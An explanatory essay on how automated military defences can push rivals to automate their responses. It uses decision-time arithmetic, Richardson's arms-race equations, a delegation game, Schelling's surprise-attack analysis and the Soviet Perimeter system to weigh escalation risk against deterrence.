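# When automated defences provoke automated responses: arms races in reaction speed

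## How one side's automated defence can push the other to automate

In an arms race in reaction speed, rival militaries keep shortening the time they need to detect and answer an attack, each partly because the other is doing the same. They do this mostly by automating, and eventually the slowest remaining step is waiting for a person to approve the shot.

The simplest case is two navies facing each other at sea. Suppose Navy A's ships carry interceptors, with an officer approving each launch, and Navy B's ships carry anti-ship missiles. Navy A then automates its defence, linking radar, computer and interceptor so that it stops missiles that used to get through. Navy B can give up on missiles, or it can buy faster ones and fire them in larger salvos timed by software instead of officers. If it chooses the second option, Navy A's crews end up with less time to react than they had at the start.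 Navy A's automated defence also lets it attack with less risk from return fire, so Navy B's captains may want defences on their own ships that react without waiting for them.

Faster attacks have already led one defender to automate. By the late 1960s the US Navy had recognised that its ships reacted too slowly for the anti-ship missiles they faced, according to Fandom's *Aegis Combat System*. It eventually responded with Aegis, which joins a ship's radar, computers and weapons into one system. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) lists it as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Aegis completes the whole sequence in seconds, though NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the navy's ships, still describes operators selecting the weapon. It is much harder to show that an automated defence then pushes the attacker to automate, and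 most of the argument is about this step.

### Decision time

How much room a person has comes down to a subtraction:

*decision time = warning time − detection time − execution time*

Warning time runs from when a missile comes within reach of the ship's radar to when it hits. Detection time is how long the sensors and crew need to establish that the object is a missile heading towards them. Execution time is how long it takes to launch an interceptor and get it far enough out to be useful. The crew has the rest of the warning time to judge whether this is really an attack, whether they might be looking at a friendly aircraft, and whether to fire.

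A hypothetical ship's radar first picks up a low-flying missile 18 kilometres away. The crew needs 10 seconds to detect the missile and 15 seconds to execute a response. All the figures here are illustrative.

| Missile speed | Warning time | Detection and execution | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 60 seconds | 25 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 450 metres a second | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
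| 900 metres a second | 20 seconds | 25 seconds | less than nothing |

Against the fastest missile, removing the officer's decision would not be enough to save the ship, because detection and execution alone take 5 seconds longer than the missile's flight. Unless the ship can see the missile sooner, its captain must let machines speed up those two steps or accept being hit.

The time for judgement also shrinks faster than the warning time. Going from 60 seconds of warning to 40 removes a third of the warning but more than half of the time to think, because detection and execution take 25 seconds whatever the missile's speed. Firing more missiles at once also leaves less time to judge each one. If seven of the slowest missiles arrive together and one officer judges them one at a time, the officer has five seconds for each. With a hundred missiles, roughly the number the Aegis radar can track,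 the officer would have about a third of a second for each.

A navy's choice of which term in the subtraction to automate matters a good deal. If machines cut detection to 2 seconds and execution to 5, the fastest missile in the table leaves a person 13 seconds to think instead of none. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) makes the same point about nuclear operations, where automation, used properly, can give decision-makers more time in a crisis. A navy that has already sped up its radar and launchers has less need to automate the judgement itself, at least until its rival fields a faster missile.

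When the machine fires on its own, it still depends on human judgement, because people wrote its rules. The rules that govern Aegis's automated responses are called "doctrine" in a paper from NDIA, an American defence-industry association. People make the decision earlier, in calmer conditions, but without knowing what the radar will show on the day. This is delegation, which means handing a decision in advance to a machine or a subordinate.

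### Sensing, blocking and retaliating

People use "automated defence" loosely for machines that do quite different things, and the differences decide how worried anyone should be.

Automated sensing finds and classifies threats but does not fire at them. It can still mislead the people who rely on it. In 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be a malfunction.

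"Automated defence" from here on means automated blocking, which stops an attack under way. An example is the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, intended for most ships without Aegis. According to the technical text *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, it automates the defence from first detection to engagement so that a ship can respond quickly to several anti-ship cruise missiles at once.

An automated retaliation system strikes back when preset conditions are met, without a new human decision. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system of this kind, Perimeter, for its nuclear forces.

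An automated defence can start a chain of strikes only if it retaliates. When Navy A's interceptor destroys an incoming missile, the exchange can end there, because nothing is flying towards Navy B. When Navy A's system fires at the ship that launched the missile, Navy B's sensors register a new attack. If Navy B has also automated its retaliation, a second strike follows, then a third, without anyone on either side deciding on any of them, and a single false alarm would be enough to start the chain.

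Blocking is also dangerous. An interceptor that mistakenly shoots down a crewed patrol aircraft kills people, and their government may choose to hit back. Horowitz and his co-authors call such a mistake accidental escalation, an escalatory act that the state never intended. They distinguish it from inadvertent escalation, where the state meant to act but did not know that it was crossing the other side's red line. In the patrol aircraft's case, though, a person still decides whether the mistake leads to another strike. The boundary between blocking and retaliation is also less clear at sea than on paper. Whatever its makers call it, a system that treats the launching ship as part of the incoming attack is retaliating.

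### In, on and out of the loop

Analysts call a machine's cycle of finding, choosing and engaging targets the "loop", and they describe human supervision by where the person stands relative to it.

With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action, but that person may exercise little judgement. The US Army operated its Patriot air-defence missiles this way in Iraq in 2003. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the operators had final authority to fire but shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted an incorrect signal from their automated radar.

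With a human *on* the loop, the machine can complete the whole cycle alone while a person watches and can veto. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis from Just Security, notes that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that operators in the field make the final call on each target, which puts them back in the loop. The same drone can fit either category, depending on how its owner runs it. This makes a rival's automation hard to judge from the outside, since the hardware looks the same.

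With a human *out* of the loop, the system operates without human involvement once it is switched on. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks enemy radars, arguably fits this description, and it did not need modern AI.

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has its own terms for much the same scale. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous, but its operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

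Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive waives that review for operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target equipment and not people. In these attacks, missiles come too fast or too many at once, so the subtraction above leaves no time for a human decision. The United States has therefore already accepted this reasoning for systems that block attacks, but it has written no such exemption for machines that strike back. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities.

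The pressure to automate also extends from blocking to targeting. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that describes an expected shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them under human monitoring. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, quotes the passage alongside a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The passage is close to an official statement of counter-automation, which means automating because a rival has. But it comes from a chapter about the future, describes only a possible need, and does not show that anyone has fielded such a system.

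### Why one side's safety can alarm the other

Navy A automated its defence to protect its sailors, but Navy B correctly saw that this also let A's fleet attack with less to fear. This is the *security dilemma*: steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe, even if neither wants a war. Good intentions do not solve the problem, because the other side cannot see them and has to plan around the equipment. Blocking cannot start a chain of strikes by itself, but it can give a rival a reason to build something faster.

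*Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis, and speed can erode it. If whoever fires first can disable the other's sensors or missiles, waiting becomes the dangerous choice, and two governments that both prefer peace can each have a reason to strike first.

Stability among nuclear powers depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a full attack. Horowitz and colleagues adopt the economist Thomas Schelling's test, under which a balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by attacking first. They predict that a state confident in its second strike gains little from automating its nuclear forces and has good reason to avoid the accidents it could cause, while a state that fears losing its arsenal or its command links may accept the risk. The prediction is based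 on incentives, not measured behaviour, but it suggests that pressure to automate should be strongest on the side that feels weaker.

*Launch on warning* is one way for a worried state to protect its second strike. The state launches its nuclear missiles when its sensors report an attack, so that the missiles are gone before the enemy's warheads arrive. It therefore has to act on what its sensors report, without waiting for an explosion to confirm it. The naval subtraction applies here too, but with minutes in place of seconds and far worse consequences for a wrong answer.

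### Races in numbers, races in speed

Some of the current competition over military drones looks like the arms race most people picture, a race in numbers where one side builds ten ships and the other builds twelve. When the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said "we need both quality and quantity", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

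In a race in speed, the sides compete over how quickly they can act. Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, uses the phrase "arms race in speed" for hypersonic weapons, manoeuvrable missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. He worries that a country hit by them early in a conventional war could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear war and launch its own weapons prematurely. Faster missiles leave a rival's officers less time to think, whereas a larger fleet can outnumber the rival without shortening that time. But enough cheap weapons arriving together in a salvo leave a defender as short of time as one very fast missile, so a programme that its sponsors describe in terms of quantity can still shorten a rival's decision time.

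A peacetime arms race is also different from escalation in a crisis. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk by the political scientist who co-wrote the nuclear paper above, separates the development and deployment of autonomous weapons from their effect on crises and wars, and traces both to greater speed and reduced human control. Escalation between automated systems could be over in minutes, whereas a peacetime race moves at the pace of budgets and committees, which leaves time to argue, copy the rival, or change course. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, a year after its announcement, a schedule its planners regard as a sprint.

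Two states might race to automate for decades without ever fighting, and states that never raced could still stumble into a fast exchange of fire with the systems they already had. Evidence that rivals copy each other's systems therefore does not show that those systems will escalate a crisis, and a simulated crisis that spirals is little evidence of why states bought them. Arms races and escalation are connected because states decide in peacetime what their systems may do in a crisis, when there is no time left to revise the rules.

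There are three main views of where this leads. The first is that the process sustains itself: each side's automation leaves the other less time to respond, so the other automates too, even if neither wants the result. The second is that automatic retaliation deters attack, because an aggressor has little to gain by striking if it knows the reply will come without anyone's consent. The third is that states have good reasons to keep people in charge and will stop short of full automation even when a rival does not.

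Analysts disagree about whether a rival's automated defences prompt a government to automate its own, or whether cheap technology would have led to the same purchases without a rival. They also disagree about whether removing the human from the decision makes a threat believable enough to justify the risk of firing on a false alarm, and about whether a person with 15 seconds, or 15 minutes, can meaningfully supervise anything. They disagree, too, about whether a government that could automate further, and suspects its rival of doing so, will hold back.

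## The case that each side's automation drives the other's

On the view that the race sustains itself, a government can sincerely prefer to keep people in charge and still automate, because it expects to lose to a rival that decides faster. The best-known version comes from Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) builds his argument around a question that Robert Work asked as US deputy defence secretary. Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines are still only helping people, and the Terminators turn out to make decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

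Scharre thinks a state could feel compelled to automate when a rival does, which he calls a classic security dilemma. After several rounds, neither side would have gained on the other, but both would be worse off because their forces would act faster than their leaders can decide. He cites poison gas in the First World War as an earlier competition that hurt everyone in it. Fear of French work on gas helped draw Germany to chemical weapons, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without either army gaining a significant advantage.

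The title of Scharre's paper denies that countries are in an AI arms race in the usual sense. Scholars normally identify an arms race by abnormal growth in military spending, and one definition he uses requires growth of more than 10 per cent a year, against a historical average of 4 to 5 per cent. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre takes his idea of an "arms race in speed" from biology, where predator and prey keep adapting to each other. Such a race would barely show in a defence budget. Detecting it requires knowing what militaries allow their machines to do, which is much harder to observe than spending.

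In October 2025 Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects the shift to machine control of combat to take decades. He said ships have had automated defences since at least the 1980s, but militaries have rarely used the automated modes in war. He pictures that small area of machine control growing until swarms of drones fight each other along an entire front, too fast for anyone to intervene. He also said that senior US officers want people in control and that militaries have choices about how they use the technology. But what works on the battlefield will eventually decide how they use it, and he worries that this will override the officers' preference for human control.

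AI could shrink decision time even if missiles never got any faster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that commanders will rely on AI to interpret the flood of information that sensors already produce, and that fighting will then speed up until people can no longer follow it. The paper adds that once several states have automated their retaliation, an accident or false alarm could become a full-scale war before anyone stepped in. It calls this a flash war, by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010, and cites MonsterMind, a leaked US cyber-defence project, as a sign that governments are already willing to let computers retaliate.

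Critch and Tsimerman (2025) illustrate the same idea with a story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Millions of drones guard the borders between hostile states, and governments write their "red lines" into the software. During negotiations, leaders tighten these rules to look tough. The automated responses are too strong for the violations that trigger them, so each response crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the fighting spreads until it kills almost everyone.

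Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility to avoid and don't show how likely it is. They cover the step from border clashes to a war that kills nearly all of humanity in only two sentences. Their account of the politics is more useful. In their story, leaders who want to loosen the rules look weak to their own voters, so automated policies are easy to tighten but hard to relax. That would make automation difficult to reverse even where speed no longer mattered.

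In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) connect this argument to the competition to build AI more capable than people. They warn that this competition would speed up the automation of warfare, leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and perhaps lead states to delegate nuclear launches to machines. Several nations have given assurances that they will not do this, but Rendall and his colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, especially a weaker power that was losing ground.

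Some officials feel this pressure. Lawfare quotes Hegseth as calling military AI a race in which "speed wins" and saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. But he was talking about how fast to adopt AI, and a country can buy AI quickly without giving it authority to fire.

All of these writers rely mainly on reasoning and analogy to explain why rivals automate and how a crisis could get out of control. Models show what would have to be true for that reasoning to work, but they can't establish that either is happening.

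### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, where he began trying to write the causes of war as equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the result, which has one equation for each of two hostile countries:

*dx/dt = ay − mx + g*

*dy/dt = bx − ny + h*

Richardson's *x* and *y* stood for the two countries' levels of arms. For a race in speed, let *x* be the share of its responses that country A delegates to machines, from 0 to 1, and *y* the same share for country B. The left-hand side, *dx/dt*, is how quickly A's share is changing, and the three terms on the right push it up or down:

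- *ay* is A's reaction to B. The more B delegates, the harder this pushes A to delegate, and *a* measures how strongly A reacts.
- *mx* is restraint. Richardson called it fatigue and had in mind the way military spending exhausts a country. With automation, accidents and distrustful officers could have the same effect, and there would be more of both as *x* rises.
- *g* is a constant push that Richardson called grievance. It would be there even if B delegated nothing, because of old hostility, for example, or because software is cheaper than sailors.

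In the second equation, *b*, *n* and *h* play the same parts for country B.

The race is stable if *mn* is greater than *ab*. Suppose B delegates one extra percentage point. Given time to adjust, A delegates *a/m* points more, and B responds by delegating another *ab/mn* points. If that response is smaller than B's original one-point increase, the increases shrink with each round and both countries settle at a fixed level of delegation. If it is larger, the increases grow with each round, and delegation rises without limit in the equations.

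Suppose, for illustration, that the two countries are alike, with *m* at 1 and *g* at 0.1. Either would settle at 10 per cent for reasons of its own if its rival delegated nothing. If *a* is 0.5, a rival at 10 per cent raises it to 15, a rival at 15 raises it to 17.5, and the two converge on 20 per cent. In general, the resting point is *g/(m − a)*. The table shows two countries that start from zero, with time in years.

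| Strength of reaction (*a*) | Delegated after 1 year | After 5 years | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 9.1% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 39% | 100% |

At 0.9 the equations are still stable, since *mn* is 1 and *ab* is 0.81, and they remain so until *a* reaches 1. But no country can delegate more than all of its responses, so both have delegated everything while the equations are still stable. Two countries whose restraint is slightly stronger than their reactions can therefore reach full delegation without a runaway race, though more slowly than in one.

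The first column of results shows the three pairs of countries less than two percentage points apart after a year, although one pair will stop at a fifth and another will delegate everything. An analyst with only a year of data, even good data, could hardly tell which of the three races they were watching.

In the model, a change in one country's circumstances also affects the other. Suppose that, in the pair that rests at 50 per cent, software gets cheaper in country A alone, raising its *g* from 0.10 to 0.12. A's resting point rises to about 56 per cent and B's to about 54, although nothing has changed inside B. For the same reason, a country that reacts weakly can hold back one that reacts strongly. If both countries reacted with a strength of 1.5, both would rise to the ceiling. If A reacts that strongly but B's *b* is only 0.2, A settles at about 36 per cent and B at about 17.

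Smith points out that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even when each pair would be stable on its own. If each country reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6, for example, any two of them settle at 25 per cent. But when all three compete, each faces a combined pull of 1.2 against a restraint of 1, so the race has no resting point. Treating the military competition between the United States, China and Russia as separate two-sided races can therefore miss this instability.

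### What survives the objections to Richardson

Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but governments sometimes do stop to think. In the model, country A responds to what B has already delegated, without considering what B will do next or whether holding back might persuade B to hold back too. Smith notes that the economist Michael Intriligator later derived equations of Richardson's type from the best strategies in a nuclear war. Careful planners can therefore behave as the model predicts, but they don't have to.

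The model also omits learning. The values of *a* and *m* stay fixed unless someone changes them by hand, whereas a navy that had just shot down its own patrol aircraft would presumably become more cautious about automation. If accidents raised *m* from 1 to 1.3 in both countries, the pair resting at 50 per cent would drop to 20 per cent. Losing a ship could have the opposite effect, by convincing a navy that its officers are too slow.

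Tests of the model on real data have given mixed results. Richardson applied it to the military spending of the two alliances before the First World War, which grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and took that growth as support. But each side's spending could have grown in the same way because of its own arms industry, or because both were responding to a third country. Dieter Senghaas, a peace researcher whom Smith quotes, thought the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". Smith is less critical, but finds limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. He considers India and Pakistan a better case, though the pattern there seemed to break down after 1997, around the time both went nuclear.

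A looser fit creates a different problem, because researchers can choose how to measure arms (by spending, share of national income or number of warheads), which years to cover and which extra variables to include. Smith warns that they can keep searching until they find a version that confirms what they already believed. Anyone applying the model to automation would have even more freedom, because no one publishes the share of responses that a military delegates to machines.

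A rival may also respond to automation with something other than automation. Smith mentions the old contest between castle design and siege equipment, in which each side's improvements prompted the other to improve something different. Navy B could answer Navy A's automated interceptors with submarines or radar jamming, without delegating any decisions to machines. That would still be an arms race, and Richardson's equations could describe it, but it would not be counter-automation.

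The equations can't forecast anything. But if two sides react to each other at all, they end up with more automation than their own reasons would have produced, and the excess grows as the strength of reaction approaches that of restraint. In the pair that settles at 50 per cent, four-fifths of the delegation exists only because of the rival. In a pair with *a* at 0.1, it would be a tenth. The arguments of Scharre and of Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore depend on militaries feeling a pressure to keep up that is strong compared with everything holding them back. It's easy to believe that this pressure exists, but neither paper measures its relative strength.

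### A delegation game

This can be fixed by modelling the governments as thinking about their choices. Smith notes that the other influential way to model an arms race is as a game in which each side chooses whether to arm. Here, each side chooses whether to keep a person supervising each response or to automate it fully. The payoffs in the table are again illustrative. A's is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

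| | B supervises | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A supervises** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B supervises, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by supervising. If B automates, A gets 1 by automating and 0 by supervising. The same payoffs apply to B, so each side does better by automating whatever the other does. Both therefore automate and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by supervising. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both chosen differently. Trust doesn't help, because A would automate even if it were certain that B would not.

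In a version with higher stakes, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that leaders might accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if refusing meant a 99 per cent chance of losing the war. Both figures are hypothetical, and the argument depends mostly on the second. Leaders who thought that refusing would raise their chance of defeat from 50 per cent to 55 per cent would have much less reason to take the risk.

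Now suppose the lone automator gets only 2, because its unsupervised weapons hit friendly aircraft or start fights it didn't want. A now prefers to supervise if B does, since 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to automate if B automates. The same is true for B. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to supervise. Call that probability *p*. Supervising gives A 3*p* on average, and automating gives it 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so A does better by supervising if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to supervise.

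If the payoff for automating alone rises to 2.8, a government needs to be 83 per cent sure that its rival is keeping people in charge before it will do the same. A government that was 70 per cent sure would supervise in the first case and automate in the second, although in both it would prefer that nobody automated. It is hard to be that sure when the same drone can run with or without a person approving its targets, and a rival can switch between the two overnight.

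The answer to Work's question therefore depends on how bad the Terminators' decisions are. If they are slightly worse than an officer's but much faster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the United States automates too. If they are bad enough to cancel most of the advantage of speed, it automates only when it isn't confident that its rival will hold back. Scharre's argument is strongest where speed decides the outcome and mistakes do little harm, conditions that fit a ship shooting at incoming missiles far better than a nuclear launch.

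The game simplifies the real choice in two ways. Governments delegate by degrees, and they see some of what their rivals do and respond over years, so a state can hold back for now and threaten to automate if the other side does. That threat can keep both states supervising their systems even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided each can tell what the other has done. Automating also isn't always a mistake. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that competing can be rational even when the rival will respond. If the rival is an aggressor, a state may want to make it less safe.

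### The burglar and the warning system

Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides in a crisis that both prefer peace can make each other more and more afraid of attack until one of them attacks. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) introduces the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

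Schelling found that a small suspicion doesn't grow with each round of this between two people who calculate calmly, though it seems as if it should. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0, so neither side had any reason to strike. Then he gave each side a known probability of attacking anyway, through error or irrationality.

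With that probability at 20 per cent on both sides, choosing to wait is worth 0.64 and choosing to attack a waiting enemy is worth 0.4, so both wait. At 80 per cent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Below 50 per cent, each side can work out that the other has no reason to strike first, and further rounds of "he thinks that I think" don't raise the probability of attack above the level that error alone would produce. Above 50 per cent, the probability of attack jumps to certainty.

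This counts against the idea that mutual suspicion alone drives rivals into war. But Schelling then considered a householder who shoots from nervousness. The more likely he thinks the burglar is to shoot, the more nervous he gets and the more likely he is to fire. The burglar sees this and grows more nervous too, so in this case the fear does compound. Schelling observes that a pair of simultaneous differential equations would describe the two men. Richardson used the same kind of feedback to describe whole countries.

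Governments can get the same result even if nobody is nervous, because they depend on imperfect warning systems, which Schelling calls the "rational, mechanical counterpart" of nervousness. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. Better equipment reduces both errors, but on a fixed budget, reducing one means accepting more of the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly set its system to react to weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to strike by mistake, which makes its rival less safe, and the rival sensibly adjusts its own system the same way.

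He notes that the best adjustment may instead be towards caution if the enemy has become harder to surprise as well as more dangerous. His calculations also imply that a government can gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who share a vault with two padlocks. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

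Countries are safest when nobody has to react quickly. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called for nuclear forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash, and above all for forces that can survive an attack. This complicates the case against automated defence, because a system that protects a country's missiles or command posts could calm a crisis by giving the government time to wait and check. Setting a machine to retaliate on weaker evidence makes the hasty launch Schelling feared more likely.

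### How false alarms add up

Schelling's model shows how the risk of a mistaken attack can grow, but its size depends on how often the machines raise false alarms. Suppose two countries have automated their retaliation, and each system has a 1 per cent chance per day of mistaking something harmless for an attack. A 30-day crisis then has 60 chances for a false alarm, 30 on each side. The chance of no false alarms is 0.99^60, or about 55 per cent, so the chance of at least one, and therefore of at least one mistaken strike, is about 45 per cent.

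If people check each alarm before a strike and catch 95 per cent of the false ones, each side's daily chance of letting one through drops from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The chance that at least one gets through on either side over the month is then about 3 per cent. If the people checking had so little time that they caught only 80 per cent, it would be about 11 per cent. The assumed rates are illustrations and do not describe any real system, but they show how much a mostly reliable human check can reduce the risk.

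The race itself could also raise the daily false-alarm rate. Scharre worries that governments in a hurry will field systems before testing them properly, and he cites the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows only that militaries cut tests to meet deadlines, since the Osprey was not an AI system and its makers were not racing a foreign rival. If a rushed warning system had twice the false-alarm rate, 2 per cent a day, the chance of at least one false alarm in the month would be about 70 per cent without human checks.

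All of these sums assume that an alarm on one day or on one side does not change the chance of another, but real alarms can share a cause. If the same atmospheric disturbance always fooled both systems on the same day, there would be only 30 separate chances, and the 45 per cent would fall to 26 per cent. But the two countries would then strike each other at the same time, and each would take the other's strike as proof that its own alarm had been correct. Human checks may also fail together, because a crew that wrongly accepts one alarm in a tense week is probably more likely to accept the next.

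The calculation also stops at the first mistaken strike. Leaders might recognise the error and absorb a small attack without replying, so a false alarm could be a disaster without starting a war. The calculation includes no penalty for rejecting a real warning, either. Someone who dismisses 95 per cent of false alarms may also dismiss some real warnings, which matters to a government that fears a surprise attack.

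Above all, the calculation leaves out deterrence. If automatic retaliation makes a rival less likely to attack on purpose, that benefit must be weighed against the added risk of mistakes. With the original figures, removing the human check raises the risk of a mistaken strike in a single month by about 42 percentage points. If a mistaken strike and a deliberate attack are equally bad, automatic retaliation would have to lower the chance of a deliberate attack by at least as much, which is possible only if an attack was already quite likely. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 a day, the added risk over the month would be about 0.06 percentage points, and even a slight gain in deterrence could outweigh it.

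## The case that automatic retaliation deters attack

Automatic retaliation strengthens deterrence only if an attacker would otherwise doubt that the target would retaliate. A nuclear attacker has good reason to doubt it, because once an attack has destroyed a country, firing back saves nobody there and could bring more warheads down on the survivors. A leader who threatens to retaliate therefore has to convince a rival that he would do so even when it no longer served a purpose.

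Schelling's solution was commitment, which means giving up one's own later choices so that others believe a threat or promise. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) apply this to nuclear weapons. They argue that public threats, forces on high alert and launch authority for junior officers all limit a leader's choices to some extent, but a person must still decide to fire. A computer would follow its rules even if the result were suicidal. People would still have to design the system and switch it on, and they might keep an override.

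Schelling also saw that a threat can work even if it isn't certain to be carried out. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, retells his example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can edge towards the drop, raising the chance that both fall, until the other gives in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

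The chance of a reply needed to deter an attack depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. Let *G* be what it gains if nobody replies, *L* what it loses if somebody does, and *q* the probability of a reply. The attacker expects a net gain only if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*, so the threat deters once *q* rises above *G/(G + L)*. If *G* is 5 and *L* is 95, any chance of a reply above 5 per cent deters the attack.

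The argument for automatic retaliation is strongest for a state that fears *decapitation*, a strike that kills its leaders or cuts their links to the missiles before they can give an order. Suppose a 30 per cent chance that a submarine crew or a surviving general will retaliate is enough to deter an attacker. A machine that raises the chance to 90 per cent then makes no difference. But if killing the leaders would cut the chance to 2 per cent, the machine could prevent the attack.

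Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took commitment to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a computer wired to a stockpile of hydrogen bombs and programmed to set them all off, covering the planet in fallout, at the signal of a nuclear attack. Nobody, including its owner, could stop this "doomsday machine". Kahn granted that some planners might like it, because the threat would be highly credible and would spare them the dangers of brinkmanship. He still did not want the United States to have one. Nobody could control it, so one failure would kill far too many people, and some newly nuclear country could set it off. A 5 per cent chance of a much smaller disaster was enough to deter the attacker in the example above, so most of the machine's extra destructiveness would not add to deterrence.

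### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, nicknamed Dead Hand, was more limited. The Soviets had already tried a system called Signal in 1967, which could send 30 ready-made orders from headquarters to missile units. Work on Perimeter's command rocket began in 1974, flight tests ran from 1979 to 1986, and the system entered service in January 1985.

Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. Land-based American missiles took about 30 minutes to arrive, which gave leaders time to launch on warning. In the 1980s, American submarine-launched missiles became accurate enough to threaten silos and command posts, and a submarine close to the coast could reduce the warning to a few minutes. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that the Soviet government also believed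 President Ronald Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war. The project was already several years old when Reagan took office, so these fears better explain why Moscow finished the system than why it started work on it.

The best-known account of how it worked comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces who helped to develop it. He spoke to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, and Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, set out the sequence:

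1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. The rest of the time it lies mostly dormant.
2. The system checks a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet soil.
3. If it finds them, it checks whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still work. If they do, and a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because officials who could order a counter-attack are presumably alive.
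4. If the links are dead, it passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

The people in the bunker could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. A summary of Thompson's article by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, described a single man with a launch button. David Hoffman, who named his book *The Dead Hand* after the system, describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker.

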